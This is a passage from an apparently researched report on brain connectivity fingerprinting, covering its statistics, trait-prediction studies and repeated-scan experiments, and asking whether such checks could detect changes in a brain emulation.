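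measurement error = 1 − r_repeat

reliable difference between identical twins = r_repeat − r_twin

Suppose a connection's strength correlates at 0.60 between repeat scans of the same person and at 0.48 between identical twins. Then 40% of its variation is error and 12% reflects reliable differences between twins. Earlier twin studies usually combined the two and would have attributed all 52% to the twins' separate experiences.

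When Raghav and colleagues mapped the combined quantity across the brain, it looked much like measurement error, while the reliable part formed a different and more orderly pattern. This suggests that identical twins differ in ways that noise doesn't explain, which is encouraging for detecting small departures from a person's profile. However, the repeat resting scans came from the same day, so if one twin was sleepy throughout the visit, the method would count the effect as a reliable difference. Raghav and colleagues also analyzed connections one at a time and didn't report how often a whole-profile check would accept someone's identical twin as the person.

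Researchers could now calculate how often the check accepts a person's twin, because the Human Connectome Project has repeat scans of many twins. If the check usually accepts the twin, it would be useless for detecting subtler changes. Even a check that rejects every twin would have passed only an easy test, since twins are separate people with different memories and wiring that developed separately. An emulation with the right wiring but slightly wrong chemistry might be closer to the original than any twin.

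### A worked example

Because nobody knows how altered copies would score, the pass mark for change detection has to come from the person's own variation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers average several of the person's sessions to make a fixed template. They correlate each of ten later sessions with the template and get a mean self-similarity of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.04. Strangers average 0.50 against the same template.

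The ten sessions are left out of the template because a session would match the template too well if it had been averaged into it. They are also not compared with each other, since ten recordings would then give 45 scores that are far from independent.

Now they want a limit that a new session from the unchanged person would fall below only 5% of the time:

limit = 0.80 − 1.833 × 0.04 × √(1 + 1/10) ≈ 0.72

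The multiplier is 1.833 because ten sessions give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. With a large baseline it would be about 1.645. The square root accounts for the uncertainty in the mean as well as the scatter of the new session. The formula assumes that the scores are normally distributed and that sessions are independent.

For verification, suppose the strangers' scores also have a standard deviation of 0.04. At a pass mark of 0.65, the false acceptance and false rejection rates are then equal, at about 1 in 11,000. This is the equal error rate.

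| Question | Emulation scores 0.74 | Emulation scores 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification: who is the closest match? | The right person | The right person |
| Verification: does the score reach 0.65? | Yes | Yes |
| Change detection: is the score below 0.72? | No, so it passes | Yes, so the check flags it |

An emulation that scored 0.70 would pass in a typical fingerprinting study, even though the person would rarely score that low. A score above 0.88 also deserves attention, because the person would exceed that only about 5% of the time and, as earlier sections described, missing scanner noise or a generic profile can push a score up.

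Passing this check is weak evidence that nothing has changed. If an alteration lowered the emulation's true mean from 0.80 to 0.78, the emulation would fail a single-session check only about 11% of the time, allowing for sampling error in the baseline. If the baseline's mean and standard deviation were exactly right, it would fail about 8% of the time. An unchanged emulation fails 5% of the time, so the check barely distinguishes it from the altered one.

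The researchers could set a stricter limit. At 0.76 the check would catch the altered emulation about 35% of the time, but it would also reject an unchanged one 20% of the time. The right balance depends on the consequences of each error. A false rejection might lead to more work on an emulation that was already faithful, whereas a false acceptance could lead people to treat an altered mind as the original person.

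### Averaging over more sessions

Recording the emulation several times and averaging the scores works better. With *m* new sessions, the square root in the formula becomes √(1/m + 1/10), so the limit moves closer to 0.80.

| Emulation sessions averaged | Limit | Chance of catching a true mean of 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 27% |
| Unlimited | 0.78 | 43% |

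An emulation could repeat its sessions hundreds of times, but even with unlimited repeats the test would miss this alteration more often than not, because ten sessions from the person leave the person's mean too uncertain. To catch the alteration about 80% of the time, the researchers would need about 50 sessions from the person and 50 from the emulation. If making the emulation destroyed the brain, they can't record more sessions from the person.

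A single score for the whole profile can also hide a change confined to a few connections. But if each of the 44,850 connections were tested separately with a 5% false alarm rate, about 2,240 would look abnormal in someone who hadn't changed. Choosing a few networks in advance and dividing the 5% among them would be better.

Averaging removes only errors that vary between sessions, but an error in the forward model would affect every session equally. If it lowered every score by 0.03, a perfect emulation would have a true mean of 0.77. The check would wrongly flag that emulation about 16% of the time with one session, rising to 71% with unlimited sessions. An error that raised every score by 0.02 would exactly cancel the effect of the alteration in the example.

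Scans of living people can have constant errors too. In *The confound of head position in within-session connectome fingerprinting in infants*, researchers matched two halves of the same scanning session for 84% of babies in one group and 91% in another. Across separate sessions, they matched only 3 of 44 babies. Babies' brains change quickly, which may account for some of the difference, but keeping the head in one position also makes the two halves of a session more alike. Cutting the session into more pieces wouldn't reveal this error, because the head position is the same in all of them.

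With an emulation, researchers can test how much error the blood-response constants might introduce. They could rerun the same simulated activity through the forward model with a range of plausible values and see how far the average score moves. If it moves by 0.03, the check can't reliably detect an alteration that lowers the score by 0.02, however many sessions they run.

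## Reading personality, ability and values from connectivity

A similarity score can show that an emulation differs from the person, but not whether the difference affects anything the person would have cared about. A more useful test would estimate traits such as intelligence or openness from both the person's baseline profile and the emulation's, then compare the estimates. Researchers have spent about a decade trying to predict traits from the connectivity of living people. For some traits they do better than chance, but not by enough to learn much about any one person.

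### Predicting a trait step by step

Finn, Shen and their colleagues developed a simple method called *connectome-based predictive modeling*. It needs a connectivity profile and a test score from each person in a group, preferably of more than 100.

1. Set some of the people aside.
2. In everyone else, correlate each connection with the test score. Keep the connections whose correlation would arise by chance less than, say, 1% of the time.
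3. For each person, add up the values of the kept connections that rise with the score. (The ones that fall with it go into a separate sum.)
4. Fit a straight line: score = m × sum + b.
5. Work out the same sum for the people set aside, and use the line to predict their scores.
6. Repeat with other people set aside until everyone has a predicted score, then correlate the predicted scores with the real ones.

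The correlation in the last step is what "accuracy" means in most of this research. Zero is no better than guessing.

Setting people aside for testing matters because there are so many connections. Finn's 268-region atlas has 35,778 of them, so about 358 would pass a 1% significance test even if connectivity had nothing to do with the trait. A sum of those 358 would fit the people used to choose them quite well but wouldn't predict the trait in anyone else. Researchers also shuffle the test scores among the volunteers many times, rerunning the whole procedure each time, to see how high the accuracy can get by chance.

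### Smaller effects in larger samples

In their 2015 study, Finn's group used connectivity to predict fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, in 118 people from the Human Connectome Project. They measured fluid intelligence with a 24-question test in which people complete visual patterns.

Dubois, Galdi and colleagues (2018), in *Resting-State Functional Brain Connectivity Best Predicts the Personality Dimension of Openness*, tried the same thing with 884 people from the same project. They first removed the part of each score that age, sex, brain size, head movement and a few other factors could account for. They also never trained a model on relatives of the people it was tested on. With cleaning and alignment like those of Finn's group, accuracy was 0.04 on one day's scans and 0.03 on the other's. It rose to 0.26 when they aligned people's brains differently and used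 a finer atlas, an hour of scanning per person and a model that gives each connection its own weight. So connectivity contains some information about intelligence, but how much researchers can extract depends heavily on the processing.

Single connections are much weaker predictors. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, used three large collections of scans covering about 50,000 people. In the strictly cleaned data from one, a study of American children, they correlated brain measures with 41 traits and background factors. The typical correlation was 0.01 in absolute value, and the largest that held up in a second sample was 0.16.

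*Replicability and generalizability in population psychiatric neuroimaging* (Marek and Laumann, 2024) reports the strongest correlation between any connection and fluid intelligence in each of the three collections. The last column below roughly estimates the strongest correlation that chance alone would produce among 77,421 independent connections.

| Collection | People | Resting scan | Strongest correlation | Expected from luck |
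|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Connectome Project, ages 22–35 | 900 | 60 minutes | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| ABCD Study, ages 9–10 | 3,928 | 20 minutes | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| UK Biobank, ages 40–69 | 32,572 | 6 minutes | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The three samples are different groups of people, so age and scan length could also explain the decline. Sample size seems to matter most. When Marek and colleagues cut the two larger samples to 900 people each, the strongest 1% of correlations with cognitive ability began at 0.11 in the children and 0.09 in the UK Biobank, close to the 0.12 in the Human Connectome Project. The shorter scans account for some of the remaining gap. Noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the measurement's reliability, which was 0.79 for the hour-long scans and 0.39 for the six-minute ones. Correcting for this raises the 0.21 to 0.24 and the 0.07 to 0.11.

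Most published brain-imaging studies are far smaller than any of these. In one public repository, the typical study had 23 participants. With 25 participants, chance can move a correlation by as much as 0.5 in either direction, so two labs studying the same connection could reach opposite conclusions. Journals tend to publish large correlations, which are the ones chance has inflated.

### Larger groups and longer scans

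Models that combine many connections predict better than any single connection. Marek and colleagues' best result in people outside the training data was 0.39, for crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge such as vocabulary). In *Choosing explanation over performance*, which used 610 people from the Human Connectome Project, accuracy averaged 0.31 for general intelligence, 0.27 for crystallized intelligence and 0.20 for fluid intelligence.

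More data improves prediction, up to a point. In *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) varied the number of people and the length of the scans. Using 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, scanned for 14 minutes each, they predicted a general cognitive score with an accuracy of 0.33. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised this to 0.45, while lengthening the scans to 58 minutes with the original 200 raised it only to 0.40.

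They explain the difference by splitting the model's error into two parts. The first shrinks as the number of people grows, however long each scan is, and the second shrinks as the total scanning time (people multiplied by minutes) grows. With short scans the second part dominates, so adding ten minutes per person helps nearly as much as adding people. Once scans pass 20 or 30 minutes, the second part has mostly gone, and only more people will help. After accounting for the cost of recruiting each volunteer, 30 minutes was the best value on average across nine datasets.

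The hours of baseline recording that an emulation needs would therefore give such a model a very good profile to work from, but they wouldn't make the model much better. Its accuracy depends on how many other people researchers have scanned and how closely the trait is related to connectivity. The general cognitive score was the easiest trait to predict. Of the 59 traits that Ooi and colleagues tried to predict in the Human Connectome Project, 30 never reached an accuracy above 0.1.

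### Personality and values

An emulation's friends would presumably care more about its personality than its vocabulary. Dubois and colleagues tried to use connectivity to predict 884 volunteers' scores on a 60-item self-report questionnaire measuring the "Big Five" personality traits (openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They could predict only openness better than chance, with an accuracy of 0.24.

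Even that figure overstates how accurate the predictions were, because a correlation can be positive when the predicted scores are far from the real ones. A stricter measure is R², the percentage by which the predictions reduce the squared error compared with guessing the average for everyone. For openness it was 2.4%. Combining the five traits into two broader ones gave an R² of 5% for the one that drew mostly on openness and no reliable prediction for the one that drew mostly on neuroticism.

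Cai, Zhu and Yu (2020), in *Robust prediction of individual personality from brain functional connectome*, report a much better outcome with 810 people from the same project, predicting every trait except extraversion. This is hard to reconcile with Dubois and colleagues, who found extraversion the most predictable trait after openness, though they could not predict it reliably. Both teams used largely the same kind of data from the same volunteers, so the disagreement probably comes from the analysis. Dubois and colleagues ran 36 versions of their analysis for each trait and published them all. For agreeableness, conscientiousness and neuroticism, small changes in processing caused large changes in accuracy, so a single favorable result for these traits is fairly weak evidence.

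None of these studies tried to predict moral or political values, which are among the main things people hope a brain-based check would cover. Openness is probably the closest trait they measured, and it would be a poor substitute. Suppose openness correlated at 0.3 with some political attitude, and connectivity were related to that attitude only through openness. A model that predicted openness with an accuracy of 0.24 would then predict the attitude with an accuracy of 0.24 × 0.3, or about 0.07.

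### Age, sleep and repeated scans

Some of the accuracy researchers achieve comes from things other than the trait. In *Individual characteristics outperform resting-state fMRI for the prediction of behavioral phenotypes*, Omidvarnia, Sasse and colleagues (2024) predicted fluid intelligence, processing speed and two kinds of memory in 20,000 people from the UK Biobank. Age, gender and head size together gave better predictions than the resting scans did. After the researchers removed the influence of these three factors, the scans predicted fluid intelligence with an accuracy of at most 0.14. They used summaries of each region's activity and connectivity, so full profiles might have done somewhat better. As a control, they also tried to predict whether people had eaten fish the day before and, as expected, could not.

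Scans predicted age and gender better than they predicted any of the four abilities. This could mislead anyone checking an emulation, because a model that mostly detects age would give a 60-year-old and their emulation similar scores as long as the emulation's connectivity still looked like a 60-year-old's, even if its memory had changed.

Sleep can cause a similar mistake. Marek and Laumann trained models on 400 children at a time to predict answers to a questionnaire about behavioral inhibition and activation, roughly how strongly someone responds to threats and rewards. The models predicted poorly when all 400 children slept well, and better when some had sleep problems. Marek and Laumann suspect that the models were learning to detect poor sleep, which correlates with the answers. If an emulation never sleeps, or its builders set its alertness slightly wrong, such a model could wrongly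 indicate a change in temperament.

Fingerprinting can also make predictions look more accurate than they are. In *Identifiability in Functional Connectivity May Unintentionally Inflate Prediction Results*, Orlichenko, Qu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to distinguish women with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, from healthy women. It was right 61% of the time when tested on women who weren't in the training data, but 86% of the time when one scan of each woman was in the training data and another was in the test data. In the second case, the model could match a woman's two scans and reuse her diagnosis without detecting signs of the illness. In the UK Biobank, the same mistake allowed a model trained on 50 people to predict age and sex as well as one trained properly on 10,000.

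Researchers testing an emulation could easily make this mistake, because they would want to include the person's baseline data when training the model. The model could then match the emulation to the person and return the person's own score. The prediction would match perfectly but contain no information about whether the trait had survived. The researchers would have to train the model without the person's data, and preferably without data from close relatives, whose profiles are also similar.

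### Identifying connections and predictive connections

In 2015, Finn's group reported that the networks that best identified people also best predicted fluid intelligence. If the same connections served both purposes, a good fingerprint match would also be some evidence that the emulation had preserved the person's abilities.

Mantwill, Gell and colleagues tested this one connection at a time in *Brain connectivity fingerprinting and behavioural prediction rest on distinct functional systems* (2022). They had two sessions from each of 339 people and identified 328 of them when matching sessions in one direction and 330 in the other, or about 97%. They then compared the 358 connections that contributed most to identification (the top 1%) with those that predicted various traits.

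| | Fluid intelligence | Language comprehension | Grip strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with predictive connections | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Number of predictive connections | 185 | 140 | 785 |
| How many were also in the identifying 358 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overlap expected by chance | 0.7 | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| Accuracy with identifying connections | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

Overlap was no greater than chance for any of the 12 traits the researchers could predict. They could not predict fluid intelligence, language comprehension or grip strength from the identifying connections alone. The overlap results were similar with three other atlases and a different prediction algorithm.

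They could also see why Finn's group had reached a different conclusion. When they counted only connections within a single network, they reproduced the earlier pattern, with the frontoparietal and medial frontal networks prominent in both lists. But two sets of connections can lie in the same network without sharing any connections. When they added connections between networks, the two lists no longer resembled each other even at the level of networks.

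The overlap counts are weaker evidence than they look. For fluid intelligence, we would expect less than one shared connection by chance, so finding none can't rule out a modest tendency for the two sets to overlap. The failed predictions are more persuasive, though not conclusive. If the model added up the identifying connections, as the standard method does, those that strengthen with a trait would have canceled out those that weaken with it. A model that weighted each connection separately might have found a relationship. With about 320 people, the study could also have missed a true accuracy of around 0.05, but a relationship that weak wouldn't help check an emulation.

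Mantwill and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much each connection varies between people. Of the 358 identifying connections, 286 were among the 5% that varied most. The predictive ones varied less. That makes sense, because a large, lasting difference in a connection helps identify people whether or not its cause affects behavior.

Finn later made much the same point with Rosenberg in *Beyond fingerprinting* (2021), which compares a purely identifying profile to a bar code, unique to a product but unrelated to its qualities. They cite an earlier finding that a connection's reliability correlates at only 0.05 with its relevance to fluid intelligence. Fingerprinting can identify people by anything stable and individual, including the way the shape of someone's head distorts the scanner's magnetic field. Finn and Rosenberg advise researchers to choose the methods that best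 predict behavior rather than those that best identify people. However, Amico and Goñi, and Elliott and colleagues, found that more identifiable or more reliable profiles also gave better predictions. Some reliability is surely necessary, because pure noise has no predictive value.

A whole-profile score can miss a change confined to a few connections, and those could be the ones related to a trait. The 185 connections that predicted fluid intelligence make up about 0.5% of the profile. If an emulation had meaningless values for all of them but was otherwise perfect, a self-similarity of 0.80 would fall to about 0.796, far above the 0.72 limit in the earlier worked example. Intelligence depends on more than 185 connections, so real damage would probably affect more of the profile and lower the score further.

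Researchers could compare the predictive connections separately. They could also ask which networks matter most for this particular person's score, but that is hard to measure. In *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict scores on two cognitive tests from scans of older adults, some of whom had dementia. They then blanked out each of seven networks in turn and ranked the networks by how much each person's predicted score changed.

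Rankings from two halves of the same scan correlated at 0.95. Rankings from separate visits, typically two years apart, correlated at about 0.61, and rankings from two different people at about 0.47. Most of the agreement between visits was therefore common to everybody. Some of these people's brains must have changed between visits, and the model was weak, with an R² of 0.05 for one test and 0.09 for the other. Still, a builder who found that a person's rankings agreed with an emulation's would mostly be confirming that the emulation resembled human brains in general.

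### Estimating the traits of one emulation

An accuracy of 0.2 can be statistically beyond doubt in a large group and almost worthless for one individual. If a prediction correlates at *r* with a trait, the real scores still scatter around the predicted ones with a standard deviation of:

remaining spread = √(1 − r²) × original spread

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. The table shows the range around the predicted IQ that contains the real IQ of 95% of people.

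| Accuracy | Spread remaining | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing the average) | 100% | ±29 points |
| 0.2 | 98% | ±29 points |
| 0.45 (the general cognitive score, with 700 people) | 89% | ±26 points |
| 0.5 | 87% | ±25 points |
| 0.9 (the same person's score on an earlier test) | 44% | ±13 points |

At an accuracy of 0.2, the scan narrows the range by less than one point on either side. An accuracy of 0.5, better than any result above for mental traits, still leaves 87% of the spread. The last row uses the reliability of 0.90 that Marek and colleagues give for a standard set of cognitive tests. If the copying had gone well, an ordinary test taken before the procedure would predict the emulation's score far better than a brain scan could.

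Similar predictions for a person and their emulation can look more impressive than they are, because a weak model predicts something close to the average for everyone. At an accuracy of 0.2, predicted IQs have a standard deviation of only 3 points, so the predictions for two random strangers will be within 5 points of each other about 76% of the time. Their real IQs will be that close only 19% of the time. If the predicted IQs of the person and the emulation were both about 101, that would be no reason to think they were equally intelligent.

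A poor prediction wouldn't count against the emulation either. The same model would predict an IQ of about 101, on average, for someone whose real IQ is 130, so a similar gap would be expected for an accurate emulation that scored 130 on a test.

An emulation that can talk can take the personality and cognitive tests directly. The models that predict scores from connectivity are trained on the results of such tests, so at best they reproduce what the tests would have shown. A scan might add something if the emulation had a reason to misrepresent itself, for example by giving the answers the person used to give. A scan would be most useful for detecting hidden changes in values, but there is no accuracy figure for values to put into the formula, and for personality the best-supported figure is 0.24, for a single trait. A researcher could say at most that an individual emulation's connectivity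 profile is a little more typical of people who score high on openness, or on cognitive tests, than of people who score low.

Another problem is that all these models compare different people, whereas the check has to detect a change in one person. A relationship between people may not hold within an individual, just as taller people weigh more on average but gaining weight doesn't make anyone taller. Suppose a faulty copy had lost 15 IQ points and its connectivity had shifted exactly as the differences between people would suggest. Its predicted IQ would then fall by r² × 15, which is 0.6 points at an accuracy (r) of 0.2 and 3.75 points at 0.5. If connectivity doesn't follow that pattern when an individual changes, the predicted score might not change at all, or it might change much more. Only repeated scans of people who have changed can show which happens.

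## Which real changes in a person show up in the profile

A connectivity profile is a useful check only if it changes when a person's character changes and otherwise stays the same. A few groups have tested whether it does this by scanning the same people before, during and after a change, usually with very few volunteers because each one needs many scans. Most of the changes were temporary, such as the effects of a drug or a sleepless night, or a spell of low mood.

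### Psilocybin

*Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain* (Siegel, Subramanian and colleagues, 2024) followed seven healthy adults through about 18 scanning visits each. On one visit, the volunteers took 25 mg of psilocybin, the psychedelic in magic mushrooms. On another, a week or two earlier or later, they took 40 mg of methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant that raised their heart rates by a similar amount. One volunteer couldn't tolerate the scanner while on psilocybin, which left six to analyze. Four came back 6 to 12 months later for a second dose of psilocybin.

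The researchers measured how far each profile was from the person's own baseline, on a scale where the typical difference between two ordinary days is 1.

| Compared with the person's own baseline | Distance |
|---|---|
| Another ordinary day | 1 |
| The three weeks after psilocybin | 1.05 |
| On methylphenidate | 1.10 |
| Doing a simple task | 1.22 |
| Moving the head a lot | 1.29 |
| On psilocybin | 3.52 |
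| Somebody else's profile | 3.53 |

While psilocybin was acting, people's profiles differed from their own baselines as much as different people's profiles differ from each other. The people had also changed a great deal, at least for a few hours, because the drug distorts the sense of time and space and can dissolve the feeling of being a separate self.

Connectivity changed more in sessions that the volunteers rated as more intense. Across all 16 drug sessions, the ratings accounted for 81% of the variation in connectivity change. That figure probably overstates the relationship, because six of the sessions involved methylphenidate, which had little effect on connectivity and presumably produced few mystical experiences. The two drugs would then form separate clusters of points, which give a high correlation even when the points within each cluster are scattered at random. More convincingly,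 when one volunteer vomited half an hour after taking psilocybin, the scans from that session looked like scans without the drug.

These results indicate that a connectivity profile depends on brain chemistry as well as wiring, because psilocybin acts mainly on one type of serotonin receptor and is unlikely to rewire much of the brain in the hour or two before a scan. An emulation with the right wiring but badly wrong chemistry could therefore fail the check, though a fault that large would presumably be obvious in conversation too. The drug's effect was smaller when the volunteers did a matching task in the scanner, so rest may be the better condition for detecting such faults.

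Siegel and colleagues measured distances but didn't test whether they could still identify people on the drug, though they might well have succeeded. Psilocybin moved nearly everyone's profile in a similar direction, mainly by blurring the separation between the default mode network (regions that are active when people daydream, remember or think about themselves) and other networks. The same shift appeared in older recordings of nine people on injected psilocybin and 16 on LSD. A shift that everyone shares moves a profile away from other people's baselines as well as the person's own, so the right person can remain the closest match. Identification could therefore miss a shift that change detection would easily catch.

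In the three weeks after the dose, profiles were almost back to normal. The one lasting difference the researchers found was a drop from 0.180 to 0.163 in the average correlation between the default mode network and the front of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. A change that small would be hard to detect in a score for the whole profile.

In clinical trials, a single dose of psilocybin has relieved depression well beyond the day of treatment. These volunteers weren't depressed, so nobody knows whether a patient whose outlook had improved would also have a nearly normal profile. If so, the check would miss a change obvious to the patient's family.

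### Depression and its swings

In 2024 Lynch and colleagues published repeated scans of six people with depression, with up to 62 sessions each over a year and a half. They mapped the borders of each person's brain networks. *Toward actionable neural markers of depression risk?* (Pizzagalli, 2024) reports that the salience network, which responds to emotionally important events such as errors and rewards, took up about 70% more of the cortex in people with depression than in healthy people. The network's size did not change as symptoms came and went.

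The enlarged network seems to reflect a lasting disposition. Among children scanned at about age 10, it was already 36% larger in 57 who later developed depression than in 57 who didn't. Buehler, Zhang and Roiser (2025) add in *A commentary on frontostriatal salience network expansion in individuals in depression* that magnetic brain stimulation, a treatment for depression, didn't alter the network's size. They point out that Lynch and colleagues did not report whether the treatment had helped, so the result is only weak evidence about how recovery affects the network.

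The size of a network is a different measure from a connectivity profile, because a network can keep its borders while the connections inside it become stronger or weaker. This seems to have happened in two patients described in Science News' *A brain network linked to attention is larger in people with depression*. When they felt less joy, the connection weakened between the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in seeking rewards, and the anterior cingulate, which is involved in decisions. Their mood therefore showed up in one connection out of tens of thousands, which fits the earlier finding that daily mood explains less than 3% of the variation in connectivity.

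Whether that is a weakness depends on what the check is for. It should ignore an ordinary bad week, and someone's vulnerability to depression is arguably part of their character in a way that today's mood isn't. But if an emulation had the person's vulnerability and was stuck in a severe depression, the person's friends would say something had gone wrong, and a check based on network size wouldn't detect it.

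The difference between patients and healthy people is less certain than the 70% suggests. It was 1.99 standard deviations in the first six patients but only 0.77 to 0.84 in three larger groups. *Moving towards precision psychiatry* (Dukart, Lotter and Eickhoff, 2024) warns that the healthy volunteers in clinical studies are often highly selected, which can exaggerate differences. Software that used network sizes to tell patients from healthy people was right about 78% of the time. But by Buehler and colleagues' count, 144 of the 181 people were patients, so unless the figure was adjusted for this, labeling everyone as depressed would have been right slightly more often. These problems don't affect the finding that the network's size stayed the same within a person, but that finding comes from very few people.

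### An arm in a cast

Newbold and colleagues (2020) studied how connectivity changes when someone stops using an arm. Three adults wore a cast on their dominant arm for two weeks and had daily scans, starting two weeks before the cast went on. Chauvin, Newbold and colleagues (2025) used the same scans to study deeper parts of the brain in *Disuse-driven plasticity in the human thalamus and putamen*.

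The volunteers used the arm in the cast 41% to 55% less than before. When the cast came off, their grip was 27% to 42% weaker, but it recovered within a week. The correlation between the left and right motor areas for the arm fell by 0.23 to 0.86, a very large change for a single connection. The motor area for the arm in the cast also became more strongly connected to a network that helps control actions, and to the thalamus and putamen, deep brain structures involved in movement. These changes reversed within two weeks of the cast's removal.

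The effect was very local. Chauvin and colleagues found no significant change in two adjacent regions that help coordinate whole-body movements. *Brain activity is not only for thinking*, a 2021 review, notes that the overall pattern of correlations was largely preserved. Identification should therefore have been easy. With a 300-region atlas, one region takes part in only 299 of the 44,850 connections, so even if all 299 changed completely, the person's self-similarity would barely fall.

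An emulation without a body might be like a person with every limb in a cast. Large bursts of activity began to appear in the idle motor areas 12 to 48 hours after the cast went on. If an emulated brain reacts the same way, its motor connections could drift from the baseline within days even if the copying was perfect. This is a good reason to run the check early or to give the emulation a simulated body to move. Researchers could also score the motor regions separately, so that a harmless change there doesn't count against the rest of the profile.

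### A night without sleep

A night without sleep makes a person tired and inattentive but presumably leaves their values unchanged. In *The Effect of Sleep Deprivation on Brain Fingerprint Stability*, Ambrosanio, Troisi Lopez and colleagues (2024) used MEG to record 23 young men at 9 a.m., at 9 p.m., and at 9 a.m. the next day after they had stayed awake all night. They used two recordings made a minute apart on the first morning as a reference. Recordings from before and after the sleepless night were less alike than the reference pair at every frequency. Morning and evening recordings from the first day were about as alike as the reference pair, except in the slowest waves.

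Sleep loss probably explains the difference, but nobody in the experiment slept normally, so some of it could have come from the passage of a night rather than the lost sleep. Most of the men still resembled themselves more than they resembled the other participants on average, which is an easier standard to meet than identification.

Ambrosanio and colleagues also report that the men whose profiles changed most found the mental tests more of an effort. But they calculate the change in effort by subtracting the second morning's rating from the first's, so their negative correlations imply the opposite. Changes in test performance and sleepiness were not significantly related to the profile.

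Wen, Pace-Schott and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger and better-designed study, *A neural signature of sleep deprivation in the human brain*. They randomly assigned 151 healthy adults to a normal night's sleep, a night awake or half a night's sleep, and trained a classifier on the fMRI connectivity of the first two groups. Given one person from each of those groups who wasn't in its training data, the classifier would correctly identify which one had stayed awake 91% of the time. About 9% of the connections contributed significantly, and they were spread throughout the brain.

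The researchers then applied the classifier to two other groups, in which each person had one scan after normal sleep and another after a night awake.

| | Group of 68 | Group of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Rested scans that it flagged as sleepless | 32% | 19% |
| Sleepless scans that it flagged as sleepless | 88% | 72% |
| People whose sleepless scan scored higher than their rested one | 94% | 89% |

The first two rows use the same cutoff for everyone, and their accuracy works out to about 77% in both groups. Comparing people with themselves works much better, which supports recording a personal baseline. But that task was also easier, because one of each person's two scans was always taken after they had gone without sleep, and someone checking an emulation would have no such guarantee.

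One recovery night didn't completely remove the effect, and the classifier still ranked a previously sleepless person above a rested one 73% of the time. Baseline recordings can therefore contain traces of poor sleep from two nights before, so a sleep log should cover several days. The pattern isn't specific to sleep loss, because scores also rose during the more exciting parts of a film. Wen and colleagues did not test identification.

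### Patients compared with healthy people

Comparisons between patients and healthy people are weaker evidence, because the patients' profiles from before the illness are usually unknown. Stampacchia, Bernasconi and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific functional networks track early cognitive alterations and minor hallucinations*, scanned 31 healthy people and 32 people with Parkinson's disease, 18 of whom had minor hallucinations, such as sensing that somebody was nearby. The researchers identified everyone by matching the first half of each scan to the second half. Ielo, Genovese and colleagues (2026), in *Brain connectivity fingerprinting as a predictive biomarker of art therapy outcomes*, used the same method on 23 other patients and also identified all of them.

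Both halves of such a scan come from the same diseased brain on the same day, so a perfect score shows that people with Parkinson's have distinctive profiles, but not that these are the profiles they had when healthy. Stampacchia and colleagues found that the most distinctive connections differed between patients with and without hallucinations, so the illness probably changes which connections make a profile recognizable.

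MEG studies of Parkinson's have produced somewhat different results. In one that Stampacchia and colleagues describe, patients were harder to identify than healthy people. In another, by da Silva Castanheira and colleagues in 2024, patients remained highly identifiable only when the researchers compared just the rhythmic part of the signal.

In the study by Ielo and colleagues, patients took a six-week course of art therapy, and their average score for movement problems fell from 37.8 to 32.5, an improvement. But all the fMRI scans date from before the therapy, so they can't show whether connectivity changed as the patients improved.

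Alzheimer's disease would be a more revealing test, because it takes away memories and often alters personality. A 2024 fMRI study by Stampacchia and colleagues found that patients' profiles were still unique, though different connections made them so. Ambrosanio and colleagues cite other research linking weaker fingerprints to worse impairment. Neither result shows whether software could match someone with advanced Alzheimer's to their own scan from ten years earlier, the comparison that resembles checking an emulation.

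The most drastic case is surgery. In 2019 Kliemann and colleagues described six adults who had lost one cerebral hemisphere to epilepsy surgery in childhood and functioned well. In the remaining hemisphere, connections within networks were about as strong as in healthy people, while connections between networks were stronger than usual. Removing half the regions in a 300-region atlas leaves only 11,175 of the 44,850 connections, so three quarters of the profile is gone, yet the rest looks fairly normal. We cannot tell how much these people changed, because they were children at the time and most of their personality developed afterwards.

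### Four kinds of case

The table sorts the repeated-scan studies by how much the person changed and how much the profile did. A change in the person counts as large if they or their friends would find it striking, even if it was temporary. The last column is partly a matter of judgment, because only the MEG sleep study measured anything close to identification.

| Change in person / profile | Case | What changed in the person | What changed in the profile | Still identifiable? |
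|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large / large | On psilocybin (6 people) | Sense of self, time and space, for hours | 3.5 times the ordinary daily difference | Possibly |
| Large / little | Swings in depression (6) | Mood, and how much joy they felt | Size of the salience network stayed the same; one connection weakened in two people | Probably |
| Small / large | Arm in a cast (3) | Less use of the arm and a weaker grip | Very large change in a few motor connections | Almost certainly |
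| Small / large | Night without sleep (23 with MEG; 68 and 54 with fMRI) | Tiredness | Lower self-similarity, and a detectable shift across the brain | Mostly |
| Neither | On methylphenidate (6) | Some stimulation | 1.1 times the ordinary daily difference | Probably |

The profile hardly changed in the weeks after psilocybin. Without a measure of how the volunteers themselves had changed, it is unclear whether this case belongs with methylphenidate or with depression.

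The only good example of the first kind is short-lived and extreme, so it doesn't show whether a milder, permanent change would have a proportionate effect. There are plenty of examples of the third kind, but none in which the whole profile moved as far as it did on psilocybin. The cast affected a few connections, and Wen and colleagues showed that software can reliably detect sleep loss, but not that the shift is large. Even head movement, which can occur without any change in the person, moved the profile more than methylphenidate did.

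The most important cases are those in which the person changes but the profile does not, because they would let a bad emulation pass. They also have the weakest evidence. The depression study measured the borders of a network, not the whole profile, and low mood is different from a change in what somebody cares about.

### Personality and values

None of these repeated-scan studies tracked personality or values alongside connectivity. Siegel and colleagues had planned to include a standard personality questionnaire among their outcomes, but dropped it when they realized they had too few volunteers to detect a change. With six people, a study can reliably detect an average change only if it is at least about one and a half times the standard deviation of the individual changes, and personality rarely shifts that much or that uniformly.

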